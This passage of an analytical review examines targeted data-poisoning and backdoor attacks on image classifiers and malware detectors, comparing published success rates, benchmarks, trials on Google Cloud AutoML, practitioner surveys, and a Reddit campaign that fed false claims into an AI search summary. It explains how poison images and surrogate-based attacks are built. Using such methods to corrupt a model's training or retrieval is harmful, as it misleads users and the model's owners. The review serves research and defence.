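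| All layers, attack on several layers | SENet18, ResNet50, ResNeXt29 and DPN92, all among the surrogates | Over 60% for each |
| All layers, attack on several layers | GoogLeNet, not among the surrogates | Very low |

With only the output layer retrained, feature collision never exceeded 50% on any victim, even with the same surrogates.

The last-layer attack failed on fully retrained networks because they could learn new features that separated the poisoned ships from the frog. ResNet18 was probably easier to attack than ResNet50 because it has less capacity to learn such features. Zhu and colleagues therefore required the polytope to surround the target after each of several blocks of layers. Features from earlier blocks separate the classes less well, and poison that works at several depths has in effect worked on several different networks.

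The paper's main result is a success rate of over 50% with 1% of the training set poisoned. That 1% is five of the 500 images used in the final round of training, or about 0.01% of all the data each victim learned from. Zhu and colleagues also chose training settings that made the victims overfit the 500 images, which favoured the attack.

In the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained the surrogate and victim models on the same 48,000 images. In a separate test, they trained the victims on different images from the surrogates, and the attack still transferred, including to unseen architectures. It worked better on large networks such as DenseNet121 than on small ones such as SENet18, perhaps because large networks overfit more. They concluded that the attack "may remain powerful" when the attacker lacks the victim's training data, at least if only the victim's output layer is retrained.

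### Moving the target to the centre

The convex polytope objective reaches zero even when the target is only just inside the polytope. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) identified this as a weakness. In the two-feature example, a target at (0.2, 1.8) also gives a loss of zero, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the victim's features differ slightly from the surrogate's and the target shifts by (−0.3, 0.3) to (−0.1, 2.1), it is beyond the end of the line between the poisons. The same shift moves a target at (1, 1) to (0.7, 1.3), which is still between them.

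Bullseye Polytope sets every weight to 1/k, so the loss is zero only when the target is at the poisons' average. Zhu and colleagues had described the collision objective for several surrogates as a version of their own objective with equal weights. Aghakhani and colleagues dispute this, and a simple example supports them. With poisons at (0, 2) and (2, 0) and the target at (1, 1), the equal-weights loss is zero, but the collision loss is (2 + 2)/2 = 2 because it penalises each poison separately for its squared distance from the target.

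Fixing the weights also removes the slowest step of the algorithm. For victims that retrained only the output layer, 4,000 iterations took 47 minutes on average, compared with 1,002 minutes for the convex polytope attack. Aghakhani and colleagues used some of the saved time to average the poisons' features over three random dropout patterns at each step.

For victims that retrained all layers, centring the target raised the average success rate by 18.25 percentage points, and averaging over dropout patterns added another 8.5, giving the paper's headline gain of 26.75 points. For victims that retrained only the output layer, the two changes together added 7.44 points. That figure is an average over all iterations of the attack, so it partly reflects how quickly Bullseye Polytope finds good poison. GoogLeNet still resisted the attack when all its layers were retrained.

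To check that the gain came from centring, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine sets of fixed, unequal weights. The attack generally worked better when the weights were closer to equal, especially on unseen architectures.

Some absolute rates are lower than Zhu and colleagues' headline suggests. The figures below are averages over eight victim models that retrained only the output layer, after 800 iterations and without the averaging over dropout patterns.

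| Poison images among the 500 | Convex polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 43% |
| 10 | 51% | 58% |

The convex polytope attack ran for only a fifth of its usual iterations here, which may have weakened it. When the surrogates shared no training images with the victim's network, both attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time, a much weaker result than "may remain powerful" implies.

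The choice of classes also helped the attack. With 800 iterations, Bullseye Polytope with averaging made victim models classify a frog as a ship 47% of the time, but it succeeded only 41% of the time across all 90 pairs of classes.

The proposition's conditions often fail in practice. The guarantee requires victims to label every poison "ship", but with five Bullseye poisons, they gave that label to an average of only 84%. Most failures occurred because some clean frogs among the 500 images had features close to the target's. Adding poison images helped by outnumbering these frogs, but larger pixel changes did not help much.

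Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledged that the poison images were noticeably noisy. The usual limit, ε = 0.1, allows each colour value to change by up to a tenth of its range. With a stricter limit of 0.03, success fell from 43% to 33%. The higher success rates therefore depend on labellers missing or ignoring the noise.

The same averaging can make an attack less dependent on one photograph of the target. Aghakhani and colleagues replaced the target's features with the average features of several photographs of the same car from different angles. Using five photographs instead of one raised the success rate on unseen angles by 16 percentage points, to about 50%, with no extra poison.

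### Matching gradients

Feature collision and both polytope attacks depend on features that the victim inherits and changes little. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, attacked victims that train a network from scratch. If the attacker could insert the target t with a false label y′, each training step would change the network's parameters θ along the gradient

g = ∇_θ L(t, y′),

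where L is the loss. Without control of the labels, the attacker can alter correctly labelled images so that their gradients together point the same way. Gradient matching does this by minimising

1 − cos(g, Σⱼ ∇_θ L(pⱼ, yⱼ)),

where yⱼ is the correct label of poison image pⱼ. For example, suppose g = (3, 4) and two poison images have gradients of (6, 0) and (0, 8). Neither points in the direction of g, but their sum, (6, 8), does. When the victim reduces its loss on these two images, it also moves towards the false label for the target. Demontis and colleagues' R is a different cosine, which compares two models' gradients with respect to the poison sample.

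Geiping and colleagues also derived a condition under which one step of ordinary training lowers the target's loss for the false label:

αM < cos γ · ‖g‖ / ‖G‖.

Here α is the step size, M bounds how fast g changes with the parameters, G is the gradient of the victim's whole training loss, and γ is the angle between g and G. (The published proposition has the ratio upside down, but the proof gives this form.) The attack therefore works if training moves in roughly the right direction and takes small enough steps.

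The condition is hard to guarantee because G includes all the clean images, while the attacker controls only the poison. The attacker also matches the gradients only at the parameters of one trained surrogate, while the victim passes through many other parameter values during training. In one measured example, the average cosine between g and the gradients of the training batches stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but turned negative after the early stages on clean data.

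Most image classifiers train on randomly shifted, cropped and mirrored copies of their images, which can destroy a carefully designed pattern of pixels. With one surrogate and 1% poison, the attack succeeded every time on victims that did not alter their images and 33% of the time on those that did. Geiping and colleagues then applied similar random changes while building the poison, which raised the second figure to 91%. They present this as a cheap substitute for an ensemble of eight surrogates, which reached 79%. (Their table lists the 79% under victims that did not alter their images. This is probably a mistake, since a single surrogate succeeded every time on those victims.)

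These were grey-box tests, in which the attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its starting weights, the order of the training images or the random changes to them. The attack succeeded 90% of the time on a ResNet-18 network when it changed each colour value by at most 16 of 255 levels. When Geiping and colleagues used the same procedure with Bullseye Polytope's objective, it succeeded 4% of the time, and with feature collision's objective, 1%. MetaPoison, an earlier attack that used 24 surrogates at different stages of training, reached 43%, so the choice of objective mattered more here than the number of surrogates.

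To test transfer between architectures, Geiping and colleagues ran 100 attacks under the rules of a benchmark designed by other researchers, poisoning 1% of the training data and changing each colour value by at most 8 levels.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each of the three architectures | 49% | 38% | 35% |

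Poison built on one ResNet-18 worked nearly as well on MobileNet-V2 as on ResNet-18, but rarely worked on VGG11. Using four ResNet-18s instead of one improved the success rate on ResNet-18 but made no real difference on the other two architectures. Each rate is based on 100 attacks and has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so the improvement may be due to chance.

Success on VGG11 rose from 8% to 35% only when the attacker included VGG11 among the surrogates. Geiping and colleagues describe the mixed set as generalising across architectures, but the attacker had used the architecture of every victim in that row. The result shows that one set of poison images can work on several known architectures, but not how well the mixed set would work on an unknown one.

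Because the attack needs only one trained surrogate and processes only the poison images, Geiping and colleagues could also apply it to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. They used a publicly available network as the surrogate and built the poison in less than four hours on graphics processors. Poisoning 0.05% of the images compromised a newly trained ResNet-18 in 80% of trials, which probably means eight out of ten. They also tried poisoned ImageNet data on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service of unknown design.

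The attack on ImageNet still worked in most runs when training data was missing. In one test, the surrogate trained on a random half of the data and the victim on another random half, which left out about half the poison as well. In another, each model was missing 70% of the data. Each test was run only five times, and the attack succeeded four times in the first and three times in the second.

### What each group counted as black-box

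Zhu and colleagues wrote that researchers had demonstrated clean-label poisoning "only in the white-box setting", citing both StingRay and feature collision. The description fits feature collision, whose attacker had the victim's network and its weights. But Suciu and colleagues had stated that StingRay needs neither white-box access nor queries to the victim, and had tested it with several kinds of surrogate.

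| Work | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Suciu and colleagues | Attacker has partial information about the algorithm | Defined as the case where "the information is public", presumably a slip for "not public" |
| Zhu and colleagues | Victim's architecture is among the surrogates, with different weights | Victim's architecture is not among the surrogates |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | Attacker knows only the victim's architecture | Attacker has no access to the victim model |
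| Geiping and colleagues | Attacker knows the victim's architecture | A commercial service whose model is hidden |

None of these definitions specifies what the attacker knows about the training data. In most of their experiments, Zhu et al. and Aghakhani et al. gave even the black-box attacker the images used to pretrain the victim's network.

The StingRay image experiments with a shallower and a narrower surrogate were black-box by Zhu and colleagues' own definition, and the attack succeeded almost as often in them as with full knowledge. Zhu and colleagues were therefore wrong to claim that nobody had explored black-box attacks of this kind. The oversight is surprising, since four of the paper's seven authors had written the feature collision paper with Suciu.

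Zhu and colleagues set a harder test in one respect. StingRay's surrogates were reduced versions of the victim's network, while DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet are separate designs. The attacker in Zhu and colleagues' test also had no control over the training batches, unlike StingRay's. StingRay's higher percentages are therefore not evidence that it transfers better than the convex polytope attack.

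## Independent tests under common conditions

The success rates in the original papers are hard to compare because each group chose its own networks, training settings and limits on pixel changes. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, rebuilt four attacks on image classifiers and ran them under the same conditions. All four succeeded much less often than the original papers suggested. Tom Goldstein, one of the study's authors, had also co-written the papers on feature collision, the convex polytope attack and gradient matching. The test was therefore not fully independent, though if anything his involvement makes the negative results more credible.

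The four attacks were feature collision, convex polytope and two backdoor attacks. In the clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker adds noise to the base images to make them hard for a network to recognise, then stamps a small patch on them so that the network learns to rely on the patch. In the hidden-trigger attack, the attacker gives the base images features similar to those of patched images, but the patch never appears in the training data.

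### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues first recreated each attack's original conditions as closely as they could. They ran 100 trials per attack. Each trial used a random target, random classes and base images, and one of ten trained networks. The original tests had used 30 trials for feature collision and 50 for convex polytope, always on the same trained networks.

Under these conditions, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time, convex polytope 88%, the clean-label backdoor 86% and the hidden-trigger backdoor 59%. The attacker had the victim's own network in these tests, so the 88% does not reproduce the results of Zhu and colleagues, who tested only networks that the attacker did not have.

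The researchers then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

| Set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Recreated original | 92% | 88% |
| Original paper's pair of classes | 80% | 83% |
| Usual optimiser and data augmentation | 51% | 19% |
| Mirror image of the target | 7% | 40% |
| Victim with a different architecture | 4% | 16% |

Image networks are usually trained using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but both original papers used another optimiser, Adam. Neither used augmentation, the random cropping and mirroring of training images. An owner has good reason to use the usual optimiser and augmentation even without an attacker in mind. They raised the small network's accuracy in the feature collision test from 74% to 86%, and augmentation raised ResNet-18's from 87% to 95%. (The 19% comes from the paper's text, while a table in its appendix gives 12%.)

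The mirror-image test matters for attacks on physical objects because an attacker who wants a camera to misclassify a particular car can't know exactly which picture the camera will take. Mirroring changes a picture less than a new angle or different light would, so these two attacks would probably do even worse in practice. Aghakhani and colleagues address this problem by using several photographs of the target.

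Schwarzschild and colleagues have less support for their claim that success rates "change dramatically" when the classes are random. The differences were 12 and 5 percentage points, and the smaller one could easily be due to chance. In both cases, the attack did better with random classes than with the pair in the original paper.

Results for the hidden-trigger attack roughly separate the effect of the victim's architecture from the effect of a mismatch between attacker and victim. The attack's success rate fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers replaced its simple network with ResNet-18, apparently for both attacker and victim. When the attacker kept the simple network and only the victim used ResNet-18, the rate was 2%. ResNet-18 was therefore harder to poison even when the attacker used it too, and the mismatch removed most of the remaining success.

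Some of the supposedly clean samples were visibly altered. Feature collision had no fixed limit on pixel changes, and the convex polytope attack could change each colour value by up to 25.5 of 255 levels. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat image that feature collision made unrecognisable and an aeroplane image that the convex polytope attack covered in heavy noise. With a limit of 8 levels, which is common in research on evasion, all four attacks became much less effective.

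One realistic change to the original transfer-learning tests helped every attack except the clean-label backdoor. In those tests, the victim retrained a network on images that overlapped with those it had already learned from. The change was to start with a network trained on CIFAR-100, whose classes are different.

Even arbitrary details could decide the result. The two backdoor attacks used different patches, and when the clean-label attack used the other attack's patch, shrunk to the size of its original one, its success rate fell from 86% to 2%.

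### Why the poisoned percentage is a poor measure

Most papers state the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the budget at 1% and varied the size of the training set.

| Training images | Poison images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200 | 76% | 76% | 4% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 72% | 55% | 30% |
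| 40,000 | 400 | 80% | 43% | 68% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% | 26% | 92% |

With 20,000 training images, the backdoor appears almost harmless and the other two attacks appear equally strong. With 50,000, the backdoor is the strongest and convex polytope the weakest. This reversal is far too large to be chance, but the explanations for it are guesses. A network may need a certain number of examples to learn a trigger, whatever their share of the data. For convex polytope, a larger training set contains more clean images similar to the target, and these may have more influence than the poisoned ones.

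The overall percentage also doesn't show how the poison is distributed across classes. These attacks usually alter images from a single class, so poisoning 1% of a dataset with ten equal classes means altering 10% of one class. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, such as ImageNet, altering 10% of one class poisons only 0.01% of the data.

To estimate how much of a class an attacker might control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of CIFAR-10's ten class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The most common source supplied between 5 and 14, depending on the class. Poisoning 10% of a class would therefore require control of about as many images as the largest source supplies, and the researchers consider that a large budget.

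### Results of the benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues then designed a standard test. Each attack could change a colour value by at most 8 levels, and every attack used the same 100 random choices of target and base images. For transfer learning, the victim started with a network trained on CIFAR-100 and retrained it on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. For training from scratch, the victim used 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned.

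The attacker received one trained ResNet-18. In the white-box test, the victim used that network. In the grey-box test, the victim used another ResNet-18. In the black-box test, the victim used a VGG11 or a MobileNet-V2, and the results for the two were averaged. A revised version of the paper added Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching and dropped the grey-box test. All figures below are success rates in per cent.

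| Attack | Only output layer retrained: white / grey / black | All layers retrained: white / grey / black | From scratch: ResNet-18 / MobileNet-V2 / VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 16 / 7 / 3.5 | 4 / 3 / 3.5 | 0 / 1 / 3 |
| Feature collision, several surrogates | 13 / 9 / 6 | 7 / 4 / 5 | – |
| Convex polytope | 24 / 7 / 4.5 | 17 / 7 / 4.5 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| Convex polytope, several surrogates | 20 / 8 / 12.5 | 14 / 4 / 10.5 | – |
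| Bullseye Polytope | 85 / – / 8.5 | – | 3 / 3 / 1 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 45 / 25 / 8 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 3 / 6 / 3.5 | 3 / 2 / 1.5 | 0 / 1 / 2 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 2 / 4 / 4 | 3 / 2 / 4 | 0 / 4 / 1 |

The project's results page lists slightly higher transfer-learning rates for some attacks, such as 22% white-box and 7% black-box for feature collision. The differences do not affect the conclusions.

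Many of the black-box success rates may reflect ordinary classification errors rather than poisoning. The retrained networks misclassified 20% to 25% of clean test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each would come up 2% to 3% of the time without any poison. Unless the researchers excluded targets that the clean network already got wrong, a measured success rate of 3.5% is hard to distinguish from no effect.

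Bullseye Polytope is the clearest example of how much less effective an attack can be when the attacker does not know the victim's network. It succeeded 85% of the time on the attacker's own network and 8.5% on other architectures. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the rates were 100% and 10.5%. Testing only white-box victims would have overstated the attack's success rate against unknown networks about tenfold.

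Using several surrogate models helped, as Zhu and colleagues had claimed, but their comparison with feature collision was unfair. They limited the pixel changes in their own attack, while feature collision only penalised them. Under equal limits, the gap between the two attacks was much smaller.

With a larger budget, feature collision overtook the convex polytope attack. The figures below are black-box success rates when the victim retrained only the output layer on 2,500 images.

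| Poison images | Feature collision, one surrogate | Feature collision, several | Convex polytope, one surrogate | Convex polytope, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 19.5% | 8% | 22% |
| 100 | 5% | 33% | 2.5% | 28% |
| 250 | 17% | 69% | 5% | 37% |

The 69% is the highest black-box rate in the benchmark, but the training set had only 250 images per class, so the attacker poisoned every image of one class. The rate also exceeds the same attack's grey-box rate of 38%, although a grey-box victim should be easier to attack. This could happen if the attacker's surrogates included the architectures of the supposedly black-box victims.

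Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many poisoning methods "do not pose a practical threat". That is a fair summary of the four attacks in the first version of their paper, none of which had a meaningful effect on networks trained from scratch. It does not fit gradient matching, which succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18 and 25% on MobileNet-V2. Bullseye Polytope also succeeded far more often against networks trained from scratch on TinyImageNet (44%) than on CIFAR-10 (1% to 3%). The margins of error on TinyImageNet imply only about 25 trials, but that is enough to establish a difference this large.

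### Easy and hard targets

The benchmark averages its results across all targets, and this can hide large differences between them. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues first posted in September 2025 and revised a year later, showed such differences in 900 attacks on aeroplane pictures.

Those attacks used gradient matching and averaged 79%, which is also much higher than the benchmark's 45% for the same method, architecture and share of poison. Xu and colleagues attacked only aeroplanes and trained their victim models for 40 passes through the data, while the benchmark's original rules specified 200. It is unclear how much either difference matters.

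To predict which targets are hard, they trained networks on clean data many times and recorded how often each network classified the target correctly. They call the result ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA):

EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1[hₘₙ(t) = y_t].

Here hₘₙ is the network in training run m after n passes through the data, t is the target and y_t is its true label. The bracketed term is 1 if the network classifies the target correctly and 0 otherwise. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 runs of 40 passes each, so a target classified correctly 3,800 times out of 4,000 has an EPA of 0.95. A target whose predicted label keeps changing during training is probably close to a decision boundary, where a little poison can push it across.

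Xu and colleagues selected the 50 targets with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, and ran 72,000 attacks on them. For aeroplanes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the high-EPA targets and 94% on the low-EPA ones. Attacks on a car with an EPA of 0.999 succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 90% for a car with an EPA of 0.68.

The network's final confidence could not replace EPA. In one test, average confidence was 99.85% on the harder targets and 99.99% on the easier ones, yet the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the harder group and 91% on the easier one. The groups differed in how consistently the networks had classified them correctly throughout training.

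The benefit of a larger poisoning budget also depended on the target. For ten hard targets, raising the poison from 1% to 5% of the training set increased success only from 64% to 73%. For ten easy targets, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with just 0.1% of the training set poisoned.

EPA is a weaker predictor for ordinary targets than a comparison of the two extremes suggests. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.51, or about 26% of the variation. On TinyImageNet, the relationship was sometimes reversed. For one false label, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of attempts against high-EPA targets and 25% against low-EPA ones. Xu and colleagues think that 500 training images per class were too few for the networks to develop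 stable predictions.

Some of the easy targets also needed no attack, because networks trained on clean data already gave them the false label. This happened in 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of target and false label. Xu and colleagues removed these pairs from one analysis, but it is unclear whether the 94% figure for low-EPA aeroplanes excludes them.

None of these experiments measures transfer between architectures. Xu and colleagues call their attacker white-box because it knows the training data, architecture and training procedure, although the victim models trained from scratch started with different random weights. They chose this setting partly because Schwarzschild and colleagues had found that success dropped severely when attackers used surrogate models.

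### Newer re-tests and attackers who adapt

A re-test usually keeps the published attack and changes the victim. This can show that a reported success rate depends on the optimiser, the architecture or the pixel limit. However, a low rate does not mean the victim is safe, because an attacker who learns of the change can redesign the attack. Only a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical proof, can rule out attacks that nobody has tried.

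Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) carried out both steps in *When Priors Backfire*. They studied unlearnable examples, a form of availability poisoning in which the owner of a set of images adds faint noise to every image so that nobody can train a useful model on the set. The noise usually works as a shortcut, because each class has a recognisable pattern of noise that the network learns instead of what the pictures show.

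Most earlier tests had used victim models trained from scratch. Li and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned all its layers on CIFAR-10. It reached 84% accuracy with clean images and between 23% and 83% with poisoned ones, depending on which of six existing methods generated the noise. The network could already recognise objects, so it relied less on the shortcut. As the researchers replaced more of its pretrained layers with randomly initialised ones, the noise became steadily more effective again.

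The most effective of the six methods also depended heavily on the architecture. It reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 23%, but a pretrained ResNet-50 still reached 71%.

Li and colleagues then designed a new attack for pretrained victims. It trains a pretrained surrogate on noisy images with their correct labels, then adjusts the noise so that, for example, a picture of a dog with the noise for "cat" is classified as a cat. The noise therefore has to override what the network learned in pretraining. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 14% for ResNet-18 and 15% for ResNet-50, where guessing would give 10%. Li and colleagues describe the result as chance level, but on CIFAR-100 the four networks tested still reached 21% to 28%, where guessing would give 1%.

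Changing only the architecture also weakens this kind of poison. *DiffUE* (2026) built unlearnable examples on ResNet-18 and trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on them. The noise was less effective on the other architectures, which the paper attributes to differences in the features the networks learn.

Longer training can have a similar effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* reviews published results on Infusion, a targeted attack that estimates which training examples have the most influence and alters them. The review, which includes no new experiment on the attack, notes that Infusion's effects on transformers and language models fade as training continues.

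A stricter rule for the poison samples can also change the result. Gradient Cancelling, the older availability attack, barely affected the network Engstrom and colleagues tested, but had caused a larger drop in accuracy in its designers' own tests. Its designers did not require every poison sample to be a valid image, whereas Engstrom and colleagues required this for both Gradient Cancelling and their own attack.

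## Tests on outside services and reports from practice

In almost all the experiments described so far, the researchers trained the victim model themselves. Much less evidence comes from systems that other people run, and most of it covers only part of an attack.

### Getting the right label from VirusTotal

StingRay's attack on Drebin works only if antivirus engines label the poison apps "benign". To test whether the engines would do so, Suciu and colleagues took the source code of benign apps, added ten features from a malicious target to each app's manifest, repackaged the apps, and submitted them to VirusTotal. They then applied Drebin's labelling rule to the engines' verdicts.

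They planned 25,482 apps for 549 targets, or about 46 per target. In 5,850 cases they could not produce a valid app, because Drebin's feature names did not match the entries in a real manifest. They submitted the remaining 19,632.

| Outcome | Apps |
|---|---|
| Engines now label the base app malicious | 7,785 |
| Base app still benign, altered app labelled malicious | 1,311 |
| Base app still benign, altered app labelled benign | 10,536 |

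An attacker who first checked each base app's current label would have submitted only the 11,847 apps whose base was still benign, and 89% of these kept the benign label. An attacker who trusted Drebin's old labels would have obtained the benign label for only 54% of the submitted apps. The rest could have harmed the attack, because apps that share the target's features but are labelled malicious train the detector to associate those features with malware.

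Suciu and colleagues think the engines learned to detect the 7,785 base apps after Drebin's creators collected their labels. The engines could also learn to detect the poison apps. If a detector's owner looks up the labels again before the next training run, an app that was labelled benign last year may now be labelled malware.

The trial tested whether poison apps would get the label the attacker wanted. Nobody retrained a deployed detector on the apps, so the trial did not show whether they would corrupt one. The researchers also changed only manifest features, and attackers limited to those features succeeded at most 32% of the time in the local experiments. Reaching the 50% success rate requires also copying features of the program code, and the trial did not show how antivirus engines would label apps changed in that way.

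### Two trials on Google Cloud AutoML

In 2020, two overlapping groups of researchers tested their poisoning attacks on Google Cloud AutoML. Customers upload labelled images and choose how long to train, and Google trains a model without revealing its architecture or training procedure.

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) ran the first trial, in *MetaPoison*. Their attack keeps 24 surrogates at different stages of training, simulates each one's next two training steps on the poisoned data, and adjusts the poison images so that those steps push the target towards the wrong label. When a surrogate finishes training, it restarts from new random weights, which stops the poison from depending on one particular network. Huang and colleagues made AutoML classify birds as dogs by reusing poisoned dog pictures built on a small network, ResNet20.

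In the second trial, Geiping and colleagues used gradient matching with a ResNet-18 surrogate to try to make AutoML classify a picture of an otter as a Labrador retriever.

| | MetaPoison | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|
| Images uploaded | CIFAR-10 | Just under 950,000 from ImageNet |
| Share poisoned | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Largest change to a colour value | 8 of 255 levels, plus slight recolouring | 32 of 255 levels |
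| Targets | 10 | 1 |
| Models trained | 20 | 5 |
| Wanted label ranked first | Over 15% of models | 1 of 5 models |
| Wanted label in the top five | Not reported | 5 of 5 models |

A success rate of over 15% among 20 models means at least four successes. If there were exactly four, the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. Huang and colleagues also tried other amounts of poison and found that 0.5% had little effect on the models' overall accuracy. With 1% poison, the attack had succeeded 72% of the time on newly trained ResNet20 networks. The rate on AutoML was probably much lower, but the comparison is inexact because the amounts of poison differed.

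The gradient matching result is harder to turn into a success rate because it comes from five runs with a single target. A system that acts on the most likely label would have made the intended mistake in one of those runs. Geiping and colleagues also had to allow larger pixel changes than in their other experiments, which makes the poison easier to notice.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a poison share of 0.1% is about one whole class. All the poison came from the Labrador class, which means the attacker must have altered nearly every Labrador picture that the service received. In the MetaPoison trial, by contrast, the poison share was 0.5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which is 250 pictures, or 5% of the dog pictures.

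In both trials, the attacker did not know the algorithm but did know the training data. The researchers acted as the customer and uploaded the complete data set of clean and poisoned images, already labelled. Their surrogate models were also trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. In the FAIL model's terms, the attacker had full instance knowledge.

A real attacker would slip a few pictures into a collection that someone else is assembling. The attacker would not know which other pictures it contained, how many of the poisoned ones the owner would discard, or what labels the rest would get. If a company had thousands of its own Labrador photographs, the attacker could no longer supply nearly the whole class. The attack can still work when data is missing, as Geiping and colleagues' ImageNet tests showed, but they did not repeat those tests on AutoML.

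### What practitioners fear and what outsiders can reach

Researchers often justify work on poisoning by citing interviews that Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, conducted with 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government. They asked each organisation which attack on machine learning would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning and six chose model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. (The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack.)

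In these answers, the organisations named the attack they thought would hurt them most, not necessarily one they had experienced or considered likely. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that many were thinking of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had induced to post abuse. One security analyst said that phishing and ordinary malware were the main threats and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems.

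Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) later surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about what an attacker could access in practice, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*.

| Part of the system | Open to outsiders | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Submitting queries | 39.5% | 48.1% |
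| Seeing outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

The remaining participants did not answer or gave access only to groups such as employees and clients.

Outsiders can rarely reach a finished training set, but they may be able to tamper with its sources. Among participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, nearly half used no public data, while 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources. A participant's share of public data is an upper limit on how much an attacker could alter this way, since nobody controls every public source.

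Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often overestimate what attackers can do. Most of the poisoning studies they considered altered 10% to 30% of the training data. That criticism applies more to availability attacks than to targeted attacks such as StingRay, whose budget never exceeded about 4.4% of the training set.

Two other findings favour the attacker. About 40% of participants let outsiders query their models, which weakens Zhu and colleagues' assumption that a poisoner cannot depend on such access. Almost half (48%) fine-tuned models from third parties. If such a model is public, an attacker can use it as a surrogate. Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope work best in these conditions, especially if the owner retrains only the output layer.

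The survey does not show how often outsiders know a model's features, the kind of knowledge that mattered most in the Drebin experiments. Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate how secret the input encoding was on a scale from 1 to 100, but left the replies out of the analysis because their spread around the middle of the scale suggested that the question had not measured anything useful. More than half of the participants worked with between 10 and 1,000 features, far fewer than Drebin's 545,333, so hiding the same share of features might have a very different effect.

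The percentages are also a rough guide to industry as a whole. Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and most worked for European or North American companies. They collected the answers in mid-2023 and did not invite people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

A newer survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little. The 12 professionals it covered, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference, are too few to rank threats. Those who had studied or worked in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning (p = 0.017 and 0.035). But these were two of six such tests, and after a standard correction for multiple tests, only the link with an education in privacy (p = 0.001) would remain significant.

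### Reported incidents

Surveys can also reveal attacks that the press never reported. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. About 17% said yes, but many of the descriptions were vague or concerned ordinary security problems such as data breaches. Only two described poisoning. One wrote of systems "being retrained to provide false outputs" and gave no details. The other said a partner company's employees, who labelled the training data and felt threatened by automation, would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort".

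The second case is a real threat to a trained model, but the employees controlled the labels and so didn't need a surrogate. Another participant described an accident that resembled poisoning. A badly configured filter had made one family of malware so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. Without an investigation, an owner could easily confuse such an accident with an attack.

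Participants who considered poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders could not reach their data. One used only data from clinical studies run by their own organisation. Others doubted that anyone would have a motive to poison the data, or relied on people to check it.

In a better-known case, the chatbot Tay retrained itself on its conversations and began posting harmful tweets within 24 hours of its launch, according to Kakkad and colleagues. If that account is right, users poisoned a deployed model. But they could talk to it and watch its behaviour change, so they did not have to predict how an unseen model would respond.

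*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), an article in the Australian trade publication AdNews, describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that posts false information for AI systems to pick up. Some posts claimed that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim to users who asked whether Trump was dead. By August, when the article appeared, the summary no longer seemed to do so.

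False posts can cause a false search answer without poisoning the model, though AdNews calls this poisoning. An AI search tool typically finds current web pages and passes their text to a language model, which summarises it. False posts can change that text without changing the model's parameters. The effect begins when the search engine finds the posts and ends when it stops using them.

To change the model itself, the posts would have to get into a developer's training data, survive any filtering and influence the training. The false claim could then appear even with web search switched off, and deleting the posts would not remove it. The article mentions no test with web search off. The claim appeared within weeks of the supposed death and later disappeared, which fits a change in the search results better than a change in the model.

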